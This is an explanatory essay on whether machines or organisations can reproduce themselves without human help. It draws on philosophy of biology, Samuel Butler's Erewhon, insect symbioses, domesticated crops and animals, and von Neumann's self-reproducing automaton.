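# Can a machine or an organisation reproduce itself without human help?

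## What does it mean to reproduce?

Reproduction is the process by which one or more individuals make a new individual of the same kind. Biologists use the word for bacteria, oaks and people. Since the mid-twentieth century, other writers have applied it to things that are not alive, such as the self-reproducing automaton that the mathematician John von Neumann designed, computer viruses, and companies that give rise to other companies. Whether a machine or an organisation can reproduce itself without human help depends partly on engineering and partly on the definition of reproduction. A photocopied page, a spreading fire and a robot that assembles a second robot each satisfy some definitions and fail others.

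In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) breaks the everyday idea of reproduction into three conditions. A new individual must come into existence, which distinguishes reproduction from growth. One or more specific existing individuals must be its main cause, which rules out things that merely appear without a definite parent. Parent and offspring must also be of the same kind, broadly understood, which excludes waste and artifacts, such as a spider's web or the cars a factory makes. The conditions do not mention life or genes, and Godfrey-Smith notes that they could apply to things that are not biological, though he also shows that each condition has problems.

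### Replicators and reproducers

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the replicator, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The standard example is a gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that Dawkins gave replicators three basic properties: longevity, fecundity (the number of copies) and copy-fidelity (their accuracy). Longevity belongs to the gene's sequence, which lasts through successive copies, rather than to any particular molecule, since a gene loses half its substance each time it replicates. Dawkins denied that whole organisms are replicators. Sex breaks up each parental combination of genes and assembles a new one, and an organism does not pass on changes to its own body. For example, a lizard that has lost a toe does not hatch young with a toe missing.

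Dawkins also drew two distinctions that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recommend to designers of machines. The first is between replicators that influence their own chances of being copied and those that don't. The second is between germ-line replicators, which could have an endless line of descendants, and dead-end replicators, which could not. A gene in a sperm cell is germ-line even if that sperm never fertilises an egg, while most genes elsewhere in the body are dead-end.

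The philosopher David Hull added the concept of the interactor to explain why some replicators spread while others vanish, which copying alone does not explain. An interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, and this interaction causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. In the textbook case of dark and pale moths in sooty woodland, the genes are the replicators and the moths are the interactors.

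Critics objected that the word "replicator" gives genes too much credit. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that genes cannot make themselves; a complex machinery of proteins uses them as models for more genes. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, accepts the point and defines replication without attributing any special power to the thing copied. Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in some relevant respect, and if X played a part in producing Y that is responsible for the similarity. Other machinery may do all the work, so "replicatee" would often be a better word for X. The definition still excludes parts that recur without being copied. Human thumbs, for example, appear in every generation, but a parent's thumb does not cause the child's thumb to resemble it.

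The philosopher James Griesemer offers a rival account that starts from the physical process of making offspring. He summarises reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a piece that can start a new individual, such as a seed or a spore. Material overlap means that the offspring begins as parts of its parents, rather than as a copy assembled from other material. Developmental capacity means that the offspring must change during its life before it can reproduce, as an acorn must become an oak before it can drop acorns. Griesemer calls such an entity a reproducer and does not require it to closely resemble its parents.

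Retroviruses such as HIV are the main difficulty for this account. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. Once inside a cell, it causes that sequence to be copied into the cell's own DNA. The cell later transcribes the sequence back into RNA and makes the proteins for new viral coats. Barring accidental recycling, the new virus contains no material from the old one, yet small variations pass reliably from parent to offspring and retroviruses evolve. Godfrey-Smith concludes that material overlap is common in reproduction but not essential, and he thinks it a stretch to say that viruses develop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer replies that this reads too much into the overlap requirement, which is mainly meant to express that parents cause their progeny.

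Taken literally, Griesemer's definition would exclude a robot that built a second robot from parts in a warehouse, however little help the two had. The first robot would contribute no matter to the second, and the second might be ready to build a third as soon as it was assembled, with no development at all. An engineering question would then be decided by the choice of definition. It is better to define a reproducer more loosely, as any entity that gives rise to a new entity of its kind, whether or not the new one is an exact copy. This definition includes the robot, the retrovirus and human parents, who are not replicators on Godfrey-Smith's test because neither parent alone is responsible for the child's overall resemblance to either.

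### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproduction

Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Philosophy of Biology*, sorts reproducers by where the machinery of reproduction is located. A bacterium is a simple reproducer. It needs energy and raw materials from outside, but it divides using its own machinery. A human being is a collective reproducer because its parts, the cells, can themselves reproduce. A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because it multiplies only by entering a cell and inducing the cell to copy the virus's genes and make its coat. The boundaries between these categories are blurred. Even a single human cell is to a slight degree a collective reproducer, because its mitochondria, the structures that handle respiration, descend from free-living bacteria and still multiply on a partly separate schedule.

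It can be hard to say whether a collective has reproduced. When a herd of buffalo grows and then splits in two, has the herd reproduced, or have only the buffalo? Someone who answers "only the buffalo" has to explain why a human birth is more than the reproduction of cells that happen to end up in a certain arrangement. Godfrey-Smith argues that collective reproduction comes in degrees, and he grades it by three features. The first is a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows, in the clearest cases to a single cell. The second is a division of labour between parts that can found a new whole, such as egg cells, and parts that cannot, such as skin cells. The third is how integrated the collective is overall.

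| Case | Bottleneck | Reproductive division of labour | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | One cell | Sharp | High |
| Oak growing from an acorn | One cell | Slight | High |
| Aspen sending up new trunks from its roots | Partial | Slight | High |
| *Volvox carteri*, a colonial green alga | One cell | Some cells swim, others reproduce | Moderate |
| Slime mould, formed when free-living cells gather | None | Partial | Fairly tight, but temporary |
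| Buffalo herd that splits | None | None | Low |

The bottleneck matters most because it forces growth to begin again from almost nothing. A small mutation in a single founding cell can alter everything that develops from it, whereas the same mutation in one cell of a grown body changes very little.

### Growth, repair and persistence

Several hundred aspen trunks may grow from one root system. Strawberries send out runners that take root and soon break off. Either case could be described as reproduction or as growth. Some botanists decide by genetics, counting everything that carries the same genes as one individual, however scattered. The ecologist Daniel Janzen applied this reasoning to dandelions, which often set seed without sex. He regarded all the plants descended from one fertilised egg as a single organism, in effect a large tree with "no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial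 roots".

The genetic criterion has other problems. It implies that a bacterium that divides without mutating has not reproduced, and that two strains competing in a dish are not undergoing natural selection, which they obviously are. The cells of one body also differ genetically. Godfrey-Smith calculates that, with about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA letter per cell division and 6 × 10⁹ letters in a human cell, each division introduces 1.8 mutations on average. Two cells that are each 40 divisions from their common ancestor should therefore differ at 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144 places. The bottleneck criterion is more usable. Dandelion seeds pass through a single cell, so dandelions reproduce. Aspen shoots and strawberry runners pass through a partial narrowing, so they are intermediate cases. Any criterion will leave some cases unclear, since biologists do not agree on what an individual is. Clarke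 (2013) counted at least fifteen candidate definitions.

Reproduction must also increase the number of things, at least potentially. A caterpillar becoming a moth is not reproduction, even though many of its cells may die and the body is largely new, because one caterpillar can yield only one moth. Repair is not reproduction for the same reason. *The Essence of Systems Chemistry* says that a self-repairing robot may make one working whole out of two broken parts, while a self-reproducing robot makes at least two wholes out of one, and the second must be able to do the same.

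Prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, are harder to classify. They induce other proteins of the same kind to take on their abnormal fold. The affected protein already has all its matter and its chemical sequence, and gets only its shape from the "parent". Godfrey-Smith doubts very much that this is reproduction rather than the transformation of something that already existed.

The broadest definitions of reproduction include mere persistence. In *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, Webster and Malcolm formally describe reproduction as a sequence of actions leading from one state of affairs that contains an entity to another that contains the entity, a copy of it or its progeny. They acknowledge that a pen lying on a desk meets this description from one moment to the next. Requiring a new individual would exclude the pen.

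### Some awkward cases

The computer scientists Webster and Malcolm prefer classifying unusual cases of reproduction to looking for a definition that excludes them. They check whether each case has a description of the thing to be reproduced and machinery that can turn the description into an offspring. Von Neumann's automaton contains both. The T4 bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, carries only the description, which it injects into a bacterium that then builds new viruses. A compiler, a program that translates source code into working programs, has the machinery, but somebody must give it its own source code before it can produce another compiler. A page on a photocopier has neither, since the copier scans the page to make the description and then prints from it. Webster and Malcolm conjecture that reproduction always requires both, whether they come from inside or outside the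 thing being reproduced. If they are right, it is useful to ask what any supposed offspring needed and who supplied it.

A photocopied page counts as a replicator under Dawkins's definition. It also passes Godfrey-Smith's causal test, because a smudge on the original appears on the copy. It fails Griesemer's definition, both because the new sheet was never part of the old one and because it does not develop.

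Fire and crystals are common counterexamples to the idea that reproduction is what makes a thing alive. Teaching notes from the University of Colorado use both, along with a robot programmed to create more robots. A burning tree that sets light to its neighbour meets the three everyday conditions: there is a new fire, an earlier fire caused it, and the two are of a kind. But it fails the causal test for replication, because peculiarities of the first fire do not carry over to the second. How hot a fire burns depends on its fuel and air, and a forest set alight by a match burns much like one set alight by lightning. Griesemer's definition is harder to apply. A drifting ember provides material overlap, so the answer depends on whether a growing flame counts as having "developed".

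A crystal fragment dropped into a saturated solution seeds new crystals, again with material overlap. Salt fails the causal test for much the same reason as fire, since dissolved salt forms the same lattice with or without a seed. But a crystal would pass if its layers had an irregular pattern that each new layer copied. *Clays and the Origin of Life* describes a similar idea behind the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's proposal that the first genetic material may have been crystals, perhaps of clay minerals.

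Mules are alive but, as sterile crosses between horses and donkeys, have no offspring. No definition makes an individual mule a reproducer, although its cells divide. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, argues that this is compatible with evolutionary accounts of life because evolution happens to populations. Natural selection presupposes that some members will leave no descendants, and a foal that dies young was still alive. Chodasewicz also discusses the biologist Eörs Szathmáry's description of two overlapping sets, the things that can evolve and the things that are alive. Most organisms belong to both. Viruses and replicating computer programs can evolve without being alive, while mules and very old animals are alive but cannot contribute to evolution. A machine could therefore reproduce without being alive.

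Worker honey bees feed and defend the colony, while the queen and the male drones reproduce. A worker is to her colony roughly what a skin cell is to a body, and on Godfrey-Smith's grading this specialisation is evidence that the colony itself is a reproducing unit. Anyone who looked only at the workers would miss the colony's reproduction. The same mistake is possible with a factory, where no single robot makes another robot but the factory as a whole might conceivably make another factory.

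### What natural selection requires

Biologists care about reproduction largely because of its part in natural selection. In 1970, Lewontin set out the standard conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must vary, the variation must lead to differences in how much they reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents more than other members of the parental generation. Biologists measure this resemblance by heritability, roughly the slope of the line relating offspring's traits to their parents'. A heritability of 0 means that differences between parents don't predict differences between their offspring, and 1 means that those differences carry over in full, on average.

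Dawkins and Hull both wrote as if evolution by natural selection must always involve replicators. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why many philosophers now disagree. Two asexual parents have sizes 0.75 and 1. The smaller has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, and the larger has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The families average 0.85 and 0.9, so the gap of 0.25 between the parents has shrunk to 0.05, which is a heritability of 0.2. Although this is very poor copying, the average size in the population rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, only because the larger parent had more offspring. With equal families it would have stayed at 0.875. Heritability can even equal 1 without faithful copying. If a parent of size 1 has two offspring of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25, the family average equals the parent's size even though no single offspring does.

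On this view, replicators are a special case. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave, who are considering the origin of life, likewise hold that the division into replicators and interactors is sufficient but not necessary for Darwinian evolution. Accurate copying needs elaborate machinery, and if that machinery evolved by selection, then selection was at work before there were replicators. Some philosophers go further and argue that entities which only differ in how long they last can undergo selection without reproducing at all, though such a population dwindles towards nothing because nothing replaces the entities that are lost.

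Defenders of the replicator concept reply that differences between parents and offspring act like mutation. On their view, the example above mixes selection with another process, and replicators show what selection does on its own. This seems a fair account of the concept's purpose, but it gives up the claim that selection requires replicators. It also leaves open how much detail to compare when deciding whether an offspring is a copy. No two objects are identical in every detail, yet almost any parent and offspring match if the description is coarse enough. Two branches of a restaurant chain, for example, are replicas if one compares their menus but not if one compares their staff.

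## Does it still count if others must help?

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early argument that machines could have a reproductive system despite needing people. It appears in the chapter "The Book of the Machines", as part of a treatise by a writer in the imaginary country of Erewhon. The writer fears that machines will develop into a new form of life, and he wants people to destroy the more advanced ones while they still can. He answers the obvious objection that machines have no reproductive system by saying that this absence is "only apparent".

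### Butler's argument

His argument runs as follows:

1. A reproductive system is any system for reproduction. It need not resemble an animal's, since plants and animals already reproduce in very different ways.
2. Machines systematically produce other machines, although people make them do so.
3. Insects do the same for many plants. Red clover cannot produce seed without the bumblebee.
4. Nobody concludes that red clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system.
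5. The need for people therefore does not show that machines lack a reproductive system, because people may be part of it.

Butler was nearly right that red clover can reproduce only with the bumblebee's help. Charles Darwin reported in later editions of *On the Origin of Species* that 100 heads of red clover produced 2,700 seeds when bees could reach them, while 100 covered heads produced none. In New Zealand, red clover set little seed until settlers brought in bumblebees in 1885. Honeybees can also pollinate it, though less well because the flowers are deep.

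The argument removes an objection but doesn't prove that machines reproduce. For that, Butler needs the second step, where he faces the difficulty that a machine for making thimbles is not itself a thimble. He answers that few creatures directly produce their own kind. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis and only then a butterfly. Ferns, which Godfrey-Smith describes, would have been a better example. The familiar leafy fern releases spores, each of which can grow into a small, flat, separate plant, and these plants produce the eggs and sperm from which new leafy ferns grow. Parent and immediate offspring look nothing alike, but the cycle comes back to a leafy fern, whereas a thimble never gives rise to another thimble machine.

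Butler suggests where to look for a cycle that does close. A complicated machine, he writes, is "a city or society", and each part of a steam engine has its own "special breeders", the machines that make only that part. Some machines might be fertile and others not, as with ants and bees. On this view, the parent of a steam engine is a large part of the engineering industry, which also makes the lathes and presses that make engines. Butler grants that the machines of his day had only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

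### What the bee does and what the engineer does

The best reply to Butler is that a bee does much less for clover than people do for a machine. The clover grows the flower, the pollen and the ovules, and it feeds the seed. The bee only carries pollen between plants, which a person with a fine brush could also do. People design a steam engine, smelt the metal, shape the parts and put them together.

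This reply combines a point about who does the building with a point about where the instructions are, and it suggests a further problem for Butler. If workers build two engines from one set of drawings, the engines are alike because they have a common source, much as siblings are, and the first may have played no part in making the second. A dent in the first engine will not appear in the second. A clover seedling, by contrast, resembles its parents because it has their genes. The engine's problem is then that it has no parent of its own kind, which is worse than having a parent that needed a lot of help. Workers could avoid this by taking an existing engine apart, measuring it and building another to match. The old engine would then be a real model for the new one, but it would do no more towards the copying than a page on a photocopier does.

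We can use biology to judge how much the other two points should matter, because many organisms rely on others to do the building, and some have lost a large share of their instructions.

### Partners without which there are no offspring

Figs and fig wasps depend on each other even more than clover and bees do. A fig is a hollow cluster of flowers that face inwards. A female wasp crawls in, pollinates the flowers and lays eggs in some of them, where her young develop. The young males mate with the females and cut a way out, and the females carry pollen to another fig. Neither species can complete its life cycle without the other, although the tree still makes its own seeds and the wasp its own eggs. Californian growers who planted Smyrna figs in the 1880s had no regular crop until they established the wasp in 1899, because the fruit dropped off unripe.

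Aphids depend on *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside specialised cells in their bodies. Aphids feed on plant sap, which is poor in some of the amino acids that animals need to make proteins, and *Buchnera* supplies what is missing. For some amino acids, insect and bacterium each lack different steps of the chemical pathway and can complete it only together. Aphid mothers pass the bacteria directly to their young. According to *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015), *Buchnera* colonised an ancestor of the aphids 150 million years ago and persists in almost all of the 5,000 aphid species.

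Aphids can lose the ability to reproduce when antibiotics eliminate the bacteria that live inside them. In *Host plants and obligate endosymbionts are not the sources for biosynthesis*, researchers gave two aphid species tetracycline or rifampicin for 12 to 14 days and then a normal diet for 10 days. This eliminated the bacteria, and both species completely stopped reproducing. The lifespan of one species, the green peach aphid, did not change significantly, so its sterility was not just a sign that the insects were dying. *Effects of Endosymbiont Disruption on the Nutritional Dynamics of the Pea Aphid* reports that treated pea aphids also lost the ability to reproduce. They were smaller than untreated aphids and contained less protein and sugar but more fat.

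An antibiotic might harm the insect as well as the bacterium. *Targeted disruption of the cls gene in Buchnera aphidicola impairs membrane integrity* describes a more precise experiment that makes that explanation less likely. The researchers injected young aphids with a synthetic molecule that interferes with a single *Buchnera* gene, which reduced the number of bacteria. Over their first ten days of giving birth, these aphids had an average of 10.9 offspring, compared with 26.8 for aphids given a control version of the molecule and 23.2 for those given only a salt solution. The difference was large, though the groups were small, with between 7 and 11 aphids each.

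Some stinkbugs allow an even simpler test, without drugs, because the mother lays small capsules of bacteria beside her eggs. In *Strict Host-Symbiont Cospeciation and Reductive Genome Evolution in Insect Gut Bacteria*, researchers removed the capsules from half of each egg mass, and most of the young from that half never acquired the bacteria. Earlier studies of two such species had found that young without capsules grew slowly, a milder effect than the sterility of the aphids.

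The wasp *Asobara tabida*, which lays its eggs in fruit-fly larvae, needs a bacterium to produce mature eggs. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* reports that every wasp in the 13 populations tested carried *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects. After antibiotics removed it, females produced no mature eggs. The same treatment did not affect egg production in *Asobara citri*, a close relative that does not carry *Wolbachia*, so the drug itself was not the cause. Treated *A. tabida* males remained fertile, and the females seemed normal in other respects.

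The eggs fail because many cells in the egg chambers die. *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes a possible history in which the wasp's ancestors responded to infection by killing off cells, and the bacterium suppressed this response. Normal egg development requires some cell death, so the wasps evolved a stronger signal to trigger it. Without the bacterium to restrain it, that signal would kill too many cells. If this is right, *Wolbachia* supplies nothing that the wasp's ancestors lacked before infection, and the wasp needs it only because wasps adapted to its presence.

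The wasp naturally carries three strains of *Wolbachia* but needs only one of them to produce eggs, according to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*. The degree of dependence varies between populations. Without any *Wolbachia*, females from a French population make no eggs, while females from a Canadian one make a few that abort. *Wolbachia Interferes with Ferritin Expression and Iron Metabolism in Insects* notes that researchers cannot keep a line of wasps free of the bacterium and have to treat new wasps just before each experiment.

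No biologist would deny that aphids and these wasps reproduce, so Butler's principle holds even when the help is indispensable. But all these animals build their own young from their own genes, so the objection that people build the machine still stands.

### When another organism does the building

Anyone who denies that a machine can reproduce merely because something else builds its offspring must say the same about viruses, the standard example of scaffolded reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to reproduce. The T4 bacteriophage has genes for some of the enzymes that copy its DNA, but the bacterium has to make those enzymes and the virus's coat, and supply the energy and raw materials. Hepatitis D is even more dependent, because it needs a human liver cell to copy its genes and a different virus, hepatitis B, to supply the proteins of its outer coat.

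A virus at least carries its own instructions, but some bacteria that live inside insects have lost many of theirs. *Buchnera* has about 640,000 letters of DNA, compared with 4.6 million in its free-living relative *E. coli*. *Carsonella*, which lives in sap-feeding insects called psyllids, has about 160,000, slightly fewer than the T4 virus. *Carsonella* lacks several genes that free-living bacteria use to copy DNA and make proteins.

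Science News' *A More Perfect Union* explains how such losses can accumulate. The bacteria may accidentally lose genes for repairing DNA, and harmful mutations then build up in other genes. Deleting a gene that no longer works does no further damage. The bacteria are also isolated inside the insect's cells. Bennett and Moran call heritable symbiosis an "evolutionary rabbit hole".

Mitochondria have gone furthest in depending on a host. *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* links the merger of their bacterial ancestors with another kind of cell to the origin of complex cells around 1.5 to 1.8 billion years ago. A human mitochondrion has only 37 genes, 13 of them for proteins. Genes in the cell's nucleus specify the other thousand or so proteins it uses. *Endosymbiosis* (2022) distinguishes organelles, which are parts of the cell, from resident bacteria by the working rule that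 organelles import proteins from their host for purposes beyond nutrition.

In *Reproduction, symbiosis, and the eukaryotic cell* (2015), Godfrey-Smith uses his three kinds of reproduction to describe a possible sequence for this history. At first, the host cell and the bacterium are both simple reproducers. Once the bacteria live inside the host and its daughter cells inherit them, the partnership is a collective reproducer. As the bacteria lose genes and come to rely on the host, their own reproduction becomes scaffolded. The line of descent from free-living bacterium to mitochondrion is unbroken, even though the machinery of reproduction moves from inside the reproducer to outside it.

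Godfrey-Smith compares this with the evolution of animal bodies, where the cells that joined together were relatives. Biologists call a union of relatives "fraternal" and a union of unlike partners "egalitarian". Partners in an egalitarian union keep separate lines of descent, so each can reproduce even if the pair does not. A young aphid gets its *Buchnera* bacteria from its mother, so the new pair descends from an earlier pair. The Hawaiian bobtail squid hatches without its luminous bacteria and collects them from seawater. The squid and the bacteria both reproduce, but the new pair does not descend from an earlier pair, because the squid's bacteria need not come from its mother's.

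Godfrey-Smith describes partnerships between these extremes in his 2009 book. Lichens combine a fungus with algae or photosynthetic bacteria. Some release packets containing both partners, but the fungus can also release its own spores, which form a new lichen only if they meet a suitable partner. Gobies, small fish that share burrows with shrimp, have a looser partnership. The fish and shrimp breed separately, so it would be a stretch to say that the pair reproduces. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) separate the physiological side of such units from the evolutionary side and identify six types. This separation is useful because partners that live as one body may still reproduce separately.

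Mitochondria are probably the closest natural parallel to a machine whose plans are mostly kept elsewhere, but they differ in two ways. A mitochondrion multiplies by dividing, so the old one is physically the source of the new ones. The genes in the nucleus also pass to daughter cells along with the mitochondria, whereas an engine leaves the factory without its plans.

### Species that need people

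Some domesticated species depend on people to reproduce, much as clover depends on bees. Maize, which farmers in Mexico domesticated from a wild grass about 9,000 years ago, makes good seeds but cannot spread them. The wild grass drops its seeds when they ripen, but maize kernels stay fixed to the cob inside a tight husk. If a whole ear falls to the ground, the seedlings come up too crowded for many to survive.

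The Cavendish banana, which accounts for a little under half of world production, makes no viable seeds. It has three sets of chromosomes rather than two, and these cannot pair properly when the plant forms sex cells. Growers dig up and replant the shoots that sprout from its base, or raise plantlets in laboratories. The shoots grow without anyone's help, so an abandoned clump can last for some time, but it can't spread far or produce new combinations of genes through sexual reproduction.

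Growers also propagate apples and grapes from cuttings. Godfrey-Smith mentions that every Red Delicious apple tree derives from one tree in Iowa. The champagne grape Pinot meunier differs from its close relative Pinot noir by a mutation in the outermost layer of cells at the growing tips. The pollen and ovules come from the layer beneath, so a seed would not inherit the mutation. A cutting contains all the layers, and growers have propagated the vine this way for hundreds of years. The helper's method of copying the vine therefore determines what its offspring inherit.

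The broad-breasted turkey is the usual example of an animal that needs human help to reproduce. Breeders selected for so much breast meat that the males are too large to mate properly, so farms produce nearly all commercial turkeys by artificial insemination. Some dogs need help giving birth because the puppies' heads are wide and the mother's pelvis is narrow. Evans and Adams surveyed British breeders for *Proportion of litters of purebred dogs born by caesarean section* (2010) and found that vets delivered more than 80% of Boston terrier, bulldog and French bulldog litters by caesarean. If vets stopped operating, bulldogs might not die out, since some give birth naturally, but their heads would probably become narrower over the generations.

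In all these species people have also chosen which individuals leave offspring, as buyers may do with AI systems. But even a domestic turkey embryo develops in the egg as a wild one does, without people building it. Domestic species therefore support Butler's principle better than they support his conclusion about engines.

### Five kinds of help

Others can provide five kinds of help with reproduction: the instructions, the builder, the parts and energy, the decision to copy, and the upkeep afterwards. "Decision" here means whatever determines whether and when copying happens, since in most organisms no one decides anything. A convenient way to find the helpers is to start with one reproducer and then look for whatever else affects its survival and reproduction. Stencel (2016) also starts with one reproducer when drawing the boundaries of a population in *The relativity of Darwinian populations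 and the ecology of endosymbiosis*.

| Kind of help | Red clover | Pea aphid | T4 bacteriophage | Broad-breasted turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Its own genes | Its own genes, plus those of *Buchnera* | Its own genes | Its own genes, in combinations that breeders choose |
| Builder | The plant, after a bee brings pollen | The aphid | The bacterium, using some enzymes specified by the virus | The hen, after a farm worker inseminates her |
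| Parts and energy | Soil, air and sunlight, with nitrogen from bacteria in its roots | Plant sap, with amino acids from *Buchnera* | The bacterium | Feed from the farm |
| Decision to copy | The plant's response to its surroundings, then the bee's visit | The aphid's physiology | Contact with a suitable bacterium | The farm or breeding company |
| Upkeep afterwards | Root bacteria | *Buchnera* inherited from the mother | None | Incubation, warmth and shelter from the farm |

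Butler's bee appears in only two places in the table, and it doesn't do most of the work in either. For a Victorian steam engine, people would appear in every row, because they drew the plans, ran the workshops, mined the coal and iron, placed the order and oiled the finished engine. Other machines helped with some of this work, mainly the building. No organism in the table needs so much from a single helper, though the virus comes close.

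### Who supplies the description and who does the copying

Webster and Malcolm use a shorter list, with only the description and the copying machinery. Asking who supplies each gives four types:

| | The reproducer supplies its whole description | Something else supplies at least part of the description |
|---|---|---|
| **The reproducer supplies all the copying machinery** | Type I: von Neumann's automaton | Type III: a compiler; a bacterium that has lost its DNA |
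| **Something else supplies at least part of the machinery** | Type II: the T4 bacteriophage | Type IV: a photocopied page |

Webster and Malcolm regard Type IV as the category for trivial cases, and they treat dependence as a matter of degree within each type. For example, a damaged T4 that could no longer inject its DNA would still be Type II but would need more help. In a longer version of the paper, they also separate active reproducers, which do something to obtain what they lack, from passive ones, which do not. T4 is active because it attaches to a bacterium and injects its DNA, while the photocopied page is passive. Clover would presumably count as active too, since its flowers attract bees with nectar. This is another difference between clover and Butler's engine, which did nothing to get a second engine built.

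The same reproducer can change type in this classification depending on what the analyst counts as an outside agent. Webster and Malcolm demonstrate this with a simple computer virus, a 14-line program that copies itself into another file. One instruction finds the file that contains the virus, which gives access to the description. Three others do the copying by writing to a temporary file, attaching its contents to the target and deleting the temporary file. If the analyst treats the computer's operating system as part of the background, like the laws of physics, and the store of files as the only outside agent, the virus does its own copying but needs help to get its description. That makes it Type III, like a compiler. If the operating system counts as an outside agent, all four instructions depend on it, and the same program is Type IV, like a photocopied page.

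Webster and Malcolm accept this result and attribute it to the choice of model. They also conjecture that any dependent reproducer must at some stage be part of a larger whole that has both the description and the machinery, as T4 is once its DNA is inside a bacterium. Drawing the boundary around the virus and bacterium together gives Type I. Conversely, the longer paper conjectures that adding a "deity" to the model makes any reproducer Type IV.

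Butler and his critic are partly arguing about such a boundary. Butler draws it around machines and people together, which takes in nearly everything needed for reproduction, while the critic draws it around the machine alone. Neither boundary is wrong, but only the critic's can settle whether a machine reproduces without human help, because Butler's includes the humans. Langton, a computer scientist whom Webster and Malcolm quote, wanted responsibility for the offspring to lie "primarily with the parent structure itself, but not totally". This is a sensible standard for reproduction in general, but it doesn't settle the narrower question of whether a machine needs people, because a machine might do most of the work itself and still be unable to finish without them.

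### Help that the helper can withhold

Finally, the engineer can refuse to help, unlike the bee. Sunlight and air are available to any plant that can reach them, and a bee pollinates clover as a side effect of feeding. Such help can fail without anyone withholding it, as pollination did in New Zealand before 1885. But a turkey farm can choose to stop inseminating its hens at any time. After a fungal disease ruined Gros Michel banana plantations in the mid-twentieth century, exporters stopped planting that variety and planted the Cavendish instead.

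Organisms can also withhold help without intending to. In some species of fig, the tree tends to drop fruits that wasps have entered without bringing pollen, and the young wasps inside die. *Buchnera* can't withhold help from aphids as safely, because it lives only inside them, and a line of bacteria that stopped supplying amino acids would usually die with its host. A helper's ability to withhold help therefore depends on what it would lose, as well as on how badly the other party needs the help. People would lose a food supply if they stopped growing maize altogether, but a single seed company loses only a sale if it turns one farmer away.

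A seed company can control who produces its hybrid maize. It makes the vigorous hybrid by crossing two inbred lines. If farmers plant the hybrid's kernels, the next generation is uneven and yields less, so most buy fresh seed every year. The maize plant can still make offspring, but only the company, which keeps the parent lines, can keep making that hybrid. An AI agent that runs on a company's model is in a similar position if that company can end its access.

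A person who helps something reproduce can be legally responsible for the copies. Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed them with weedkiller and saved seed from the plants that survived. These plants carried a resistance gene that Monsanto had patented. When the company sued, Bowman argued that soybeans sprout naturally, so the beans had made the copies and he had not. In 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected what Justice Elena Kagan called the "blame-the-bean defense". The beans carried their own instructions and built their own seeds, but the court held Bowman responsible because he had chosen to plant, spray and harvest the crop.

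## Can a machine hold everything needed to build itself?

A soybean contains the instructions for another soybean plant and, given soil, water and light, the means to grow one. Until the late 1940s nobody had shown that a machine could contain as much. Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* repeats a story in which René Descartes told Queen Christina of Sweden that animals were a kind of machine. She pointed to a clock and told him to make sure it had offspring. No clock could reproduce, and there seemed to be a reason why none ever could.

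### The old objection and the regress

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann set out a reason to doubt that a machine can hold everything needed to build itself. A machine that makes another must in some sense contain a complete description of it, as well as equipment to interpret the description and do the work. The maker therefore seems to have everything the product has and more, just as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Each generation of machines would then be simpler than the last.

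Living things, however, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and some lines of descent have become far more complicated over time. Von Neumann returned to this problem in his 1949 lectures, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He observed that the two views contradict each other, though each seems obvious in the right frame of mind. By "complication" he meant how difficult a machine's tasks are, though he thought the number of its parts would do as a crude measure.

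If the description is part of the machine, an exact copy of the machine must include it too, so the description apparently has to describe itself. Scientific American compares this to an architect drawing a perfect plan of the studio where the plan hangs. The plan would have to show a small plan, which would have to show a smaller one, and so on. Builders following any plan the architect could finish would leave a blank space on the wall where the plan should hang.

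### Von Neumann's solution

Von Neumann borrowed his main idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. In the 1930s Turing had shown that a single computing machine can do the work of any other, even a much larger one, if it has a description of the other machine on a tape. Turing's machine only writes symbols. Von Neumann imagined one whose output is other machines, floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of loose parts. It has four components:

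- **A, the constructor**, builds any machine whose description it is given. This is the universal constructor.
- **B, the copier**, duplicates any description without interpreting it, like a device that punches a second paper tape to match the first.
- **C, the controller**, switches A and B on in the right order and releases the finished product.
- **D, the description**, covers A, B and C. It does not cover D.

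Reproduction takes three steps:

1. C starts A, which follows D as instructions and builds a new A, B and C from loose parts.
2. C starts B, which copies D as plain text.
3. C attaches the copy of D to the new machine and cuts the machine loose.

The process starts with one A + B + C + D and ends with two. In the 1949 version, the copying comes first and A uses up one copy of D as it builds, but the result is the same.

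The regress never begins, because the new machine gets its description from the copier. The architect's plan would show a studio with a photocopier in it. The builders would build the studio and the photocopier, copy the plan and hang the copy on the wall.

Von Neumann argued that the scheme is not circular, even though D describes a machine that uses D, because the steps happen in a definite order. A, B and C are designed to handle any description, so a designer can finish them before writing D. Adding D afterwards does not change them.

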